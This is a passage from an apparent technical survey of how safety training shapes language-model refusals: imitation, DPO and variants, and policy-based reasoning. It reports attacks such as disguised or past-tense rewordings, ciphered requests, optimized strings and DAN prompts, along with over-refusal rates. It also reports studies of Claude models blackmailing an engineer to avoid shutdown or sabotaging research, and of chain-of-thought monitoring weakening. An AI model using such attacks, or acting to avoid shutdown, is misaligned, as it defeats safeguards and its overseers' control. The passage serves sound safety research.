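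Neither study tested refusals. A puzzle has a checkable solution, and researchers can list the parts of the prompt that might change, but not every way an attacker might disguise a request. But work closer to safety also finds that the data matter. *Beyond SFT* (2025) argues for reinforcement learning in reasoning models, partly because the safety gains from imitation varied so much with the dataset.

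### Faults of the examples and faults of the loss

Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, varied the examples for refusals while keeping the imitation loss. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on 250 harmful requests, in most cases with 500 harmless ones. Some versions put the harmless requests into the same seven disguises as the harmful ones, so that the disguise no longer indicated which answer to give. Some also taught the model to restate the undisguised request before answering:

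| Training examples | Reworded harmful requests refused | Difficult harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 22.1% | 25.7% |
| Harmful only | 38.7% | 65.6% |
| With plain harmless requests | 40.8% | 72.7% |
| With disguised harmless requests | 43.6% | 76.0% |
| With plain harmless requests, restating the request | 47.5% | 52.9% |
| With disguised harmless requests, restating the request | 63.6% | 69.7% |

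Better examples made refusals much more robust, but over-refusal stayed far above its original level. Wu and colleagues reduced over-refusal to 17.4% by adding two terms to the loss. One penalized the model for leaning towards refusing a request in some disguises and answering it in others. The other pushed the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The resulting model refused 46.7% of reworded harmful requests, about twice the original rate, and the success rate of 15 unfamiliar kinds of attack fell from 48.3% to 16.8%.

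The ordinary imitation loss scores each example separately, so it never directly requires the same decision for two wordings of one request. It also can't distinguish a harmful answer from a differently worded refusal, and it can concentrate on the first few tokens. Well-chosen examples can partly make up for these faults in the loss. But the usual examples lack reasons for refusing, disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests that look harmful. Models improved when researchers added these without changing the loss, so most of the weakness on reworded requests probably comes from the examples. Knowing that a model was trained by imitation is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a reworded request unless we also know which examples it imitated.

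## Refusals learned from preferred and rejected answers

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, such as a refusal of the wallet request and a list of pickpocketing tips. This could in principle teach the model to tell a harmful answer from a differently worded refusal, a distinction the imitation loss doesn't make. How much it helps depends on how training uses the rejected answer.

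### Turning comparisons into scores

The reward model in RLHF gives each answer y to a request x a score r(x, y). As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, developers usually assume that scores predict people's choices according to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(people choose y⁺ over y⁻) = exp(r(x, y⁺)) / [exp(r(x, y⁺)) + exp(r(x, y⁻))] = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

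Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the refusal scores 2 and the tips score 0, people should choose the refusal 88% of the time. Scores of 102 and 100 would make the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Training fits the reward model by minimizing this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

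L_reward = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The language model then writes its own answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(P ‖ P_ref)

P is the model in training and P_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy from the end of imitation training. The KL term penalizes the model for moving away from the reference, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without this penalty, the model could start producing unusual text that the reward model scores too highly.

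In RLHF, the pickpocketing tips affect the language model only through the reward model. The language model writes its own answers and learns to avoid the ones that the reward model scores badly.

### Removing the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss from a known result about the RLHF objective. For any reward, the model that maximizes it is

P(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

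where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer, which is impractical. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln [P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the request, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting that difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, again averaged over the comparisons:

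L_DPO = −ln σ( β ln [P(y⁺ | x) / P_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β ln [P(y⁻ | x) / P_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

It is convenient to write this as −ln σ(βm), where m is the margin:

m = ln [P(y⁺ | x) / P_ref(y⁺ | x)] − ln [P(y⁻ | x) / P_ref(y⁻ | x)]

The margin starts at zero and grows as the model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the reference model does. DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution under these assumptions, but DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, while RLHF continually trains on new ones generated by the model.

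### Adding a contrast to imitation

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, also drop the reference model, along with the separate stage of imitation training. They define the probability of an answer with n tokens as an average per token, so that long answers don't automatically count as unlikely:

ln P̄(y | x) = (1/n) × [ln P(y₁ | x) + … + ln P(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)]

They convert this into odds and add a contrast to the imitation loss:

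odds(y | x) = P̄(y | x) / [1 − P̄(y | x)]

L_ORPO = −ln P̄(y⁺ | x) − λ ln σ( ln [odds(y⁺ | x) / odds(y⁻ | x)] )

Suppose P̄ is 0.8 for the refusal and 0.2 for the tips. The odds are 4 and 0.25, so their ratio is 16. The imitation term is −ln 0.8 = 0.22, and the contrast term is −ln(16/17) = 0.06 before it is multiplied by λ. Hong and colleagues set λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their main models, so ORPO mostly imitates the preferred answer and only mildly penalizes the rejected one. They designed it for general instruction-following. Vennemeyer and colleagues have since compared it with other methods on matched data.

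### What a rejected answer adds

Training a model to imitate good answers can also make bad answers more likely. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of dialogues with human preferences. Both the preferred and rejected answers became more probable, and some rejected answers ended up more probable than the preferred ones. Much of what the model learned may have been the conversational style that both kinds of answer share.

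A rejected answer lets training push against specific words. Take the earlier example of three possible first words, and treat each as a complete reply, with "Sorry" preferred and "Sure" rejected. These are the pushes on the raw scores, leaving aside the overall size of the DPO step:

| First word | Probability before training | Push from imitation | Push from DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sorry" | 0.1 | +0.9 | +1 |
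| "Unfortunately" | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| "Sure" | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1 |

DPO doesn't penalize "Unfortunately", but it wouldn't penalize "Certainly" either, and that could start the same pickpocketing tips.

The DPO loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so it can improve while the preferred answer becomes less likely. If the refusal becomes half as probable and the tips a hundred times less probable, the margin still grows by ln 50, or 3.9. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. When they trained a small OLMo model to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. The table can't show this effect because it treats the scores as independent. In a real model, words with similar meanings often have similar internal representations, so training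 that makes "Never" less likely can also make "No" less likely.

The same thing can happen to refusals. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Many of the training pairs contained two refusals, one labelled as better than the other. To find such pairs, they scored the similarity of the two answers:

similarity = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

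H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the model's activations over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers. Removing the pairs whose two answers were most similar prevented the collapse more effectively than adding an imitation term to the loss. A rejected answer therefore helps only if it differs enough from the preferred one.

### Why DPO can stop early

Rafailov and colleagues show that each DPO step changes the model in proportion to

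β × σ(−βm) × [∇ ln P(y⁺ | x) − ∇ ln P(y⁻ | x)]

The part in brackets is the change to the weights that makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor σ(−βm) shrinks as the margin grows. With β = 0.1, it takes these values:

| Margin m | Weight σ(−βm) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.007 |

This weight applies to the whole pair of answers, so a large margin from the opening words also slows learning about the later words. Suppose training raises the probability of the refusal's first token from 0.01 to 0.99, which adds ln 99 = 4.6 to the margin. It also makes each of the first five tokens of the tips 20 times less probable, which adds 5 × ln 20 = 15.0. The margin is now 19.6 and the weight is 0.12, about a quarter of its starting value, although the probabilities of the later tokens have not changed. If the opening words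 raise the margin to 50, learning almost stops and the refusal stays shallow.

*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) offers some evidence that most of the margin comes from the early part of an answer. Cutting the answers in a general preference dataset to between a quarter and half of their length had little effect on models trained with DPO. But a quarter of a long answer is far more than five tokens, and the study did not cover refusals specifically.

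Rafailov and colleagues found that training without the shrinking weight could make the model's output degenerate, so developers can't simply remove the weight to get deeper refusals.

### Thirteen open models and optimized strings

Early evidence seemed to strongly favour preference optimization. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested 13 open models against optimized strings. Six of the models (two each from the Gemma, Llama-2 and Starling families) had safety training with RLHF or DPO. Strings found on imitation-trained models had almost no effect on those six. Even strings optimized directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points.

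The expanded journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), reports how quickly the search succeeded. This table combines those results with the rates of harmful answers to plain requests from the first version:

| | Safety training | Harmful answers to plain requests | Increase after 100 search steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Preferences | 0.0% | 0 points |
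| Starling-7B-β | Preferences | 1.0% | 0 points |
| Copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Imitation | 0.2% | 40 points or more |
| Saferpaca-7B | Imitation | 2.1% | 40 points or more |
| SelfAlign-7B | Imitation | 4.8% | 40 points or more |
| Vicuna-7B | Imitation | 12.0% | 40 points or more |

On plain requests, several of the imitation-trained models looked about as safe as the others. The difference appeared only under attack.

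But these models also came from different developers, who used different data and different amounts of safety training. Several of the preference-optimized models had also gone through extensive red-teaming, in which people look for ways to break a model so that its developers can fix the weaknesses they find. Reddy (2025), in a talk titled *Jailbreaking Aligned LLMs, Reasoning Models & Agents*, said it was not clear whether the training method or the red-teaming explained the gap. He also said that Llama 3 was easier to break than Llama 2, although Meta used preference optimization for both.

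There were exceptions in both directions. OpenChat-3.5, which had no preference-based safety training, resisted strings found on other models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which learned from human preferences, was vulnerable to them.

The copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat removes some of these differences because it has the same base model and size as the original. Meade and colleagues made it by training the Llama-2 base model to imitate the chat model's answers to ordinary user conversations. The copy refused plain requests almost as reliably as the original but lacked its resistance to optimized strings. This shows that two models can answer plain requests similarly and still differ greatly in robustness. It doesn't show that preference optimization made the difference, because the copy also wasn't trained on the original's safety data.

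In a better-controlled comparison in the journal version, Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter LLaMA model on HH-RLHF twice, once with imitation and once with DPO. The search broke the DPO model just as quickly, and the strings raised its rate of harmful answers by a similar amount. The researchers suggest that the model may have been too small, or the data inadequate, for DPO to work well. One pair of small models can't settle the question, but DPO showed no advantage in the only comparison that held the base model and dataset fixed. The robustness of the larger models may therefore come more from the rest of their safety training than from preference optimization itself.

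### Separating refusal from suppression

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that the DPO loss is badly suited to refusals. It stops reinforcing a refusal once it is somewhat more likely than the harmful answer, even though developers want the refusal to be almost certain. It also doesn't directly penalize harmful answers missing from the training data, so training may make them more likely.

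Their alternative, DOOR, has one term for learning to refuse and another for suppressing the harmful answer:

L_DOOR = −ln P(y⁺ | x, first k tokens of y⁻) − (2/β) ln σ( −β ln [P(y⁻ | x) / P_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

The refusal term is the same as in Qi and colleagues' recovery training, and its weight stays at 1 however large the margin becomes. Because it is an imitation loss, it also lowers the scores of tokens outside the example, including some that could start unfamiliar harmful answers. The suppression term makes the known harmful answer less likely than it is under the reference model, and weakens as that answer becomes unlikely.

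A second version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the refusal tokens that matter most:

token weight = [P_DPO(token) / P_ref(token)]^(1/τ)

P_DPO comes from a separate model trained with DPO, and τ was 5 in the main tests. If that model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the weight is 9^(1/5), or about 1.55. A token with the same probability under both models has a weight of 1.

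Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B on 400 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, along with 400 harmless examples. These are the attack success rates for Llama:

| | Forced opening | Optimized strings | Multi-turn attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original chat model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% |
| Imitation with harmful beginnings | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% |
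| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% |

DPO did clearly worse than imitation against forced openings, but about equally well against optimized strings. The pattern was the same for Gemma. The string test was easier than Meade and colleagues' direct attack, because the search program had found the strings on the original models rather than on each trained one. None of the methods helped Llama much against multi-turn attacks.

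The models' probabilities fit the argument about early stopping. DPO mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens, while imitation with harmful beginnings changed probabilities more evenly across the answer. After a harmful beginning, the DPO model gave refusal tokens an even lower probability than the original model did.

How much of the gap comes from the loss is less clear. Training on harmful beginnings helped both methods, and the DPO model in the table may or may not have had them, though in a separate comparison they helped DPO less than imitation. Zhao and colleagues also set β to 0.5, which gives a margin of 20 a weight of only 0.00005, compared with 0.12 when β is 0.1. A smaller β might therefore have made DPO look better. Both models also had safety training before the experiment, so the results show how well each method strengthens existing refusals rather than how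 well it teaches them from scratch.

W-DOOR may also make a model refuse more safe prompts. The Llama model trained with it refused 44.0% of a set of XSTest prompts, compared with 40.9% for the original model and 45.6% for the one trained with DPO. The absolute rates are hard to interpret because Zhao and colleagues describe the set as 350 safe prompts, but XSTest has only 250.

### Weighting reasoning and answer separately

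In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason about safety before answering, then examined the models' failures. In about 15% of the failures, either sound reasoning was followed by an unsafe answer or faulty reasoning was followed by a safe one. Ordinary DPO labels the whole output as preferred or rejected, so it can reward bad reasoning that comes before a good answer.

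Their method, AW-DPO, has a judge model score the harmfulness of the reasoning and the answer separately. If d_reasoning and d_answer are the differences in those scores between the preferred and rejected outputs, the loss is

w_reasoning = d_reasoning / (d_reasoning + d_answer)

w_answer = d_answer / (d_reasoning + d_answer)

L_AW-DPO = w_reasoning × L_DPO(reasoning) + w_answer × L_DPO(answer)

If the rejected output's reasoning is 1 point more harmful and its answer 4 points more harmful, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and training concentrates on the answer. Each part also has its own margin, so a large margin in the reasoning no longer slows learning about the answer.

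Hu and colleagues tested four base models on plain harmful requests and about 20 ways of rewording them. These are the average attack success rates:

| | Imitation of safe answers | Followed by DPO | Imitation of safety reasoning | Followed by AW-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.0% | 9.1% | 7.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3% | 1.0% | 7.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
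| Mistral-7B | 30.2% | 3.8% | 6.6% | 0.9% |

Adding a preference stage after imitation made every model much more robust to rewording. But Hu and colleagues built the preference pairs from disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak, so some of the improvement may come from training on disguised requests rather than from comparing preferred and rejected answers. The table has no measure of over-refusal.

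AW-DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO is smaller and less consistent. The two started from different imitation-trained models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. On Llama-2-7B, most of the difference came from translated requests, which succeeded 26.4% of the time after DPO and 4.1% after AW-DPO. On that model, ordinary DPO let through fewer plain requests (6.6% against 8.4%) and persuasive rewordings (1.5% against 2.8%). However, when Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with each loss on the same data, AW-DPO was better on both safety and general ability.

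AW-DPO was also less effective when the pairs came from another model. When Hu and colleagues trained the other three models on pairs made from Llama-2's outputs instead of each model's own, average attack success rose from 0.6% to 1.9% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 0.8% to 1.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.9% to 3.1% for Mistral. A model may learn more from a rejected answer that it might have given itself.

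## Refusals reasoned from a written policy

Policy-reasoning training teaches the model to recall a written rule and apply it to the request before answering. The rule gives the model a reason to refuse a request for pickpocketing tips, whereas a preference label only marks the refusal as better than the tips. Of the four methods, this one seems the most likely to produce refusals that depend on what a request means.

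OpenAI introduced this method, called deliberative alignment, in December 2024 and used it on its o-series reasoning models. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) blame many failures of earlier safety training on two limitations: models had to answer at once, with a fixed amount of computation no matter how hard the case was, and they had to infer the rules from large sets of labelled examples. Deliberative alignment removes both limitations, so a better refusal could come from training on the written rules or from reasoning before answering.

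### From policy to training data

The starting point is a reasoning model that OpenAI has trained to be helpful without any safety data. Such a model writes a chain of thought, a stretch of working, before its answer. Call the policy s, the request x, the chain of thought c and the answer y. Training then takes four steps:

1. Developers label each request with a category of harm and put the policy for that category in the prompt. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, which amounts to sampling from P(c, y | s, x).
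2. A grader, which is a language model that also has the policy, scores these examples, and developers discard the poor ones.
3. Developers delete the policy from the prompts and train the model to imitate the remaining examples, minimizing −ln P(c, y | x).
4. The model writes new attempts, and reinforcement learning makes more probable the ones that the grader scores well against the policy.

The model generated the examples with the policy s in its context and is then trained to predict them from x alone. As its predictions improve, its behavior without the policy becomes more like its behavior with it. Researchers call this context distillation.

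A chain of thought that cites a rule is harder to predict from a list of alarming words than a bare apology is, but a model might still learn to do it. It could write "This falls under the policy on theft" as a stock phrase whenever it sees the word "steal". If all the training requests are plainly worded, a rule based on wording can still fit the training data as well as a rule based on meaning.

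The quality of the examples depends on the grader. Suppose the model writes 1,000 examples, of which 100 misapply the policy, and the grader accepts 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the mistaken ones. Training uses 855 correct examples and 10 mistaken ones, so the error rate falls from 10% to 1.2%. But if the grader misapplies the policy in the same way as the model and accepts 95% of both kinds, the error rate stays at 10%. The same grader scores the attempts in the fourth step, so it would reward the same mistakes there. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, worries that this loop, in which a model helps to produce and judge its own training data, could entrench a mistake in the initial set-up. OpenAI compares the results with human evaluations only after the training cycles are complete.

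### How constitutional AI differs

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, also starts from written principles. A model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and developers train it on the rewrites. A model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices replace human judgments in reinforcement learning. A principle against helping with crime would influence both the refusal in the wallet example and the comparison that favors it. But training would give the model only the refusal and its score, so the model would have to infer the principle from them.

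| | What the written rules shape | What the model learns to write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constitutional AI, original version | Rewritten answers and comparisons | Answers |
| Deliberative alignment | Chains of thought, answers, filtering and scores | Reasoning that refers to the rules, then answers |

Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes deliberative alignment as constitutional AI plus chain of thought. That is a fair summary of how developers make the data, since both methods use AI models to turn a written document into training examples. OpenAI puts more weight on what those examples contain. By its account, constitutional AI uses the rules to produce labels and the model never learns their text, whereas deliberative alignment includes the content of the rules in the training examples through the chain of thought.

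### What OpenAI reported in 2024

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all long since superseded. On jailbreak prompts from StrongREJECT and safe prompts from XSTest, o1 balanced resisting attacks and answering harmless requests better than the other models, so a general increase in refusals can't explain the result. Many things besides safety training still could, because o1 differed from the other models in many ways, notably by reasoning at length before answering.

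OpenAI claims that the training generalized strongly to situations outside the safety data. Encodings and languages missing from that data are a natural test, because Wei and colleagues found that in cases like these a model could understand a request without having learned to refuse it. In OpenAI's published example, a user disguises a request for untraceable payment methods with a simple letter cipher and tells o1 not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request, identifies that the user wants to avoid the police, refers to the policy on wrongdoing and refuses.

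The example suggests that once the chain of thought contains the request in plain English, the model only has to refuse a familiar kind of sentence, rather than recognize harm in a cipher. This doesn't obviously require a policy, since Wu and colleagues' model, which had no written rules, also refused more reworded requests after learning to restate them plainly.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't break the claim down by encoding or language, so it is hard to say how far the generalization extends. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* is a small study with one base model and five languages. It recommends that developers who train on chains of thought test whether translating both the prompts and the chains of thought makes the model safer. Translation would be unnecessary if a policy learned in English carried over completely.

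Past-tense rewrites were a clear exception. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used them to get past o1-preview's refusals on most requests. The model can read a past-tense question correctly without decoding anything, reason about the policy, and still conclude that the user is asking about history. Deliberation probably helps most when working out what a request means makes the harm obvious, and least when a harmless reading remains plausible.

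Mowshowitz adds that attackers designed the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests for models that don't deliberate. Attacks aimed at the chain of thought might do better. Peng and colleagues' experiments support this concern, since reasoning models became much less safe when they had to continue from another model's unsafe reasoning.

### Which stage does the work

Guan and colleagues also tested the training stages separately. They found that imitating the policy-based reasoning gave the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety, and that reinforcement learning refined that reasoning. This suggests that much of the effect comes from a form of imitation training.

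Other evidence supports this. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) tried reinforcement learning without the imitation stage and found that this left a safety gap of more than 10 percent at three model sizes. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had gone through only pretraining and imitation, and found remarkably similar scores across a range of safety tests. The Gemini comparison shows that imitation can account for most of a current model's measured safety, although it didn't test deliberative alignment.

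OpenAI's later work addresses broader questions. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) studies whether rewarding good behavior in realistic situations improves behavior elsewhere. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines how documents about AI affect what a model expects AI agents to do.

OpenAI later found that reading the chain of thought catches problems less reliably in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, a chain of thought that cites the right rule will be weaker evidence that the rule led to the refusal.

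### Copying policy reasoning into smaller models

In OpenAI's version, the model learns from chains of thought it wrote itself. Developers of smaller models often use a stronger reasoning model as a teacher instead. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested this approach on all 42 pairings of 7 teachers (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) and 6 students (0.5 to 14 billion). Each teacher was given the relevant policy and wrote chains of thought and answers. The students were trained to imitate a filtered set of these without being shown the policy, and some then went through reinforcement learning.

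Larger teachers gave safer answers to the training prompts, but their students were not consistently safer. For particular students, some large teachers produced less safe results than smaller ones, even when teacher and student shared a base model. This gap between teacher and student persisted after reinforcement learning. A weak teacher did clearly reduce a student's general ability. The largest student, Qwen-2.5-14B, lost 48% to 57% of its performance on general tests after copying the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

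A student could also give both safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request. Of the requests a student had answered harmfully on a single try, a significant fraction got safe answers more than half the time. The unsafe answers usually still contained reasoning, so the students had learned to deliberate but did not always reach a safe conclusion.

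Pathmanathan and Huang then compared each trained student with the same model before this training, to find what distinguished the student's safe answers from its unsafe ones. They measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, averaged over the prompt and answer, and the cosine similarity between their activations at the last token. Divergence was lower and similarity was higher for unsafe answers, which means the student was closer to the original model when it gave them.

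They used the second measure to choose the answer with the lowest similarity out of eight. These are the average relative reductions in attack success compared with a single answer, using activations from the twelfth layer. DAN is a set of jailbreak prompts:

| | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After imitating policy reasoning | 28.2% | 31.3% | 35.4% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 21.9% | 35.3% | 48.0% |
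| After ordinary instruction training | 0.8% | −0.5% | 2.3% |

For the students that had imitated policy reasoning, choosing an answer at random made little difference to attack success, but choosing the answer the student was most certain about raised it by 46% to 87%. A student's confidence was therefore a poor sign that its answer was safe.

Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the unsafe answers to behavior left over from the original model. This is plausible, but the measurements don't establish it. Because safety training makes refusals more probable and harmful answers less probable, refusals should look less like the original model's output almost by construction. Pathmanathan and Huang also suggest that the uncertainty may be a by-product of teaching a model to reason, because their method hardly helped after ordinary instruction training. Another explanation is that instruction training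 changes a pretrained model's format, style and general behavior, so distance from the pretrained model may reveal little about safety in particular.

The same classifier, Llama Guard, filtered the study's examples, supplied the reward in reinforcement learning and judged the final answers, so some of the improvement after reinforcement learning may come from the model learning what that classifier accepts. Choosing the least similar answer lowered scores by 7.6% on arithmetic and 11.4% on general knowledge. Neither test measures over-refusal, which selecting unusual answers could easily increase.

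### Deep but uncertain

Pathmanathan and Huang use "deep" in their paper's title to mean safety that goes beyond a shallow refusal. Their main evidence comes from an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites a request to get the model to comply. The attack succeeded against the original Llama-3.2-1B 88% of the time and against the version trained on policy reasoning 68% of the time. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the rate fell from 68% to 18%. These results are evidence of robustness to reframing, but they don't show depth in Qi and colleagues' sense, which would require measuring how well the model recovers after a harmful opening to its response.

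"Uncertain" means that the model's decision on a given request varies from one attempt to the next. Suppose a student answers a particular harmful request safely 75% of the time, and each attempt is independent:

| | Chance of a harmful result |
| --- | --- |
| One attempt | 25% |
| More than half of eight attempts are harmful | 3% |
| At least one of eight attempts is harmful | 90% |

This student would look very safe if a developer could generate eight answers and follow the majority, but an attacker who could submit the request eight times would nearly always succeed. How robust the training seems therefore depends on whether the developer or the attacker chooses among the answers, which a single attack success rate doesn't show.

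This uncertainty also weakens the case that the student model has adopted the policy as a firm rule. If it had, it should make the same decision each time, at least in clear cases. The student seems to have learned something closer to a tendency to reason its way to the rule's conclusion.

### Training on reasons

Anthropic has tested the value of explanations in a different setting. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could act on its own, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Nobody asked the model to do any of these things, so the tests measured misbehavior, not refusals.

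The first remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. This had surprisingly little effect. The researchers then generated examples with extra instructions in the prompt, such as being open about uncertainty and respecting established rules, and deleted the instructions before training, much as in deliberative alignment. The AI in the new examples behaved just as well but was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. These are the average rates of misbehavior on three tests:

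| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behavior with reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More good behavior with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last row's examples, a person has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Training on them still improved the AI's behavior in tests where it faced the dilemma itself and could act, and gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests mainly improved results on those tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

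In the last stage of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, training on advice left the misbehavior rate at 19%, close to where it started. The method and subject were the same in both cases, so the content of the explanations evidently mattered a great deal.

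Kutasov and colleagues also taught the constitution directly, by training on synthetic documents about it and stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, a large set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. The benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic's training therefore no longer fits OpenAI's description of constitutional AI, in which the model sees only the labels that the principles produce.

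Declining to harm someone on one's own initiative is a different task from recognizing that a stranger's request is a disguised attempt to get harmful information, so results on the first task do not establish that refusals trained with reasons will also generalize better. Kutasov and colleagues think that training directly on the relevant cases is sensible for narrow problems, including weakness to a specific jailbreak. The past-tense repair is an example, since training on a few stock refusals of past-tense requests was enough to fix that weakness.

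There are also doubts about how often such transfer happens. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, on a team that studies the inner workings of its models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Lindsey added that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and found some that transferred well, while Lindsey was describing how such training often turns out. A developer's statement that a model learned from reasons would therefore not be enough to predict how far its good behavior extends.

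### The policy, the thinking or the teacher

When a model trained on policy reasoning resists more attacks, the cause may be that it learned the policy, that it reasons before answering, or that it copied a stronger teacher model. If the benefit comes from reasoning before answering, it might disappear when a user turns reasoning off, and a model that reasons well without any policy might be just as robust.

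A stronger teacher can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's method trains the model on its own chains of thought, and Claude Sonnet 4 improved after training on advice it had written itself. Pathmanathan and Huang also found no consistent benefit from larger teachers. But the choice of teacher still matters, since replacing GPT-4o with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher made the student's refusals much weaker in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

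Reasoning at answer time probably accounts for part of the gain. According to Mowshowitz, o1 resisted attacks somewhat better when it had more computation for reasoning. More computation at that point doesn't add to the model's knowledge of the policy, so this improvement must come from the reasoning itself. Mowshowitz also suggests that a model could detect most jailbreaks in circulation by checking whether the prompt looks like one, which would require very little knowledge of OpenAI's rules.

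But some evidence suggests that the written rules help too. Wang and colleagues' student model, taught by DeepSeek, became much safer when DeepSeek had more detailed guidelines. The Claude documents also support this, because they taught the constitution without example conversations to copy. Models that recalled more of the constitution also behaved better in the blackmail test. This correlation is hard to interpret, though, because those models had often trained on more documents. The documents also included stories of good behavior, so knowledge of the rules may not explain the whole effect.

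Kutasov and colleagues' main experiments don't rule out reasoning at answer time. The researchers turned off extended thinking, Claude's separate reasoning before an answer, when they made the training data. But the examples still contained explanations visible to the user, and a model trained on them wrote out its options at length in the blackmail test before deciding.

A model might not need to memorize the policy. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* trained models to retrieve safety rules when needed. For comparison, it trained another version on chains of thought that presented the same rules as things the model already knew. That version had the worst general reasoning scores in all four settings. Memorizing rules may therefore harm general reasoning in a way that looking them up does not.

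A controlled experiment could separate the three explanations. Researchers would start from one reasoning model and one set of requests, and train four students by imitation. Two would copy a stronger teacher's reasoning, and two would copy the starting model's own. In each pair, the model writing the examples would see the policy for one student but not for the other. The researchers would match the number and length of the examples, then test every student twice on reworded requests, once with reasoning and once with an immediate answer.

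| If the gain comes from | The experiment should show |
| --- | --- |
| Learning the policy | Students of writers who saw the policy do better, even when they answer at once |
| Reasoning at answer time | Every student does better when it reasons, and the policy makes little difference |
| A stronger teacher | Students of the stronger teacher do better, with or without the policy |

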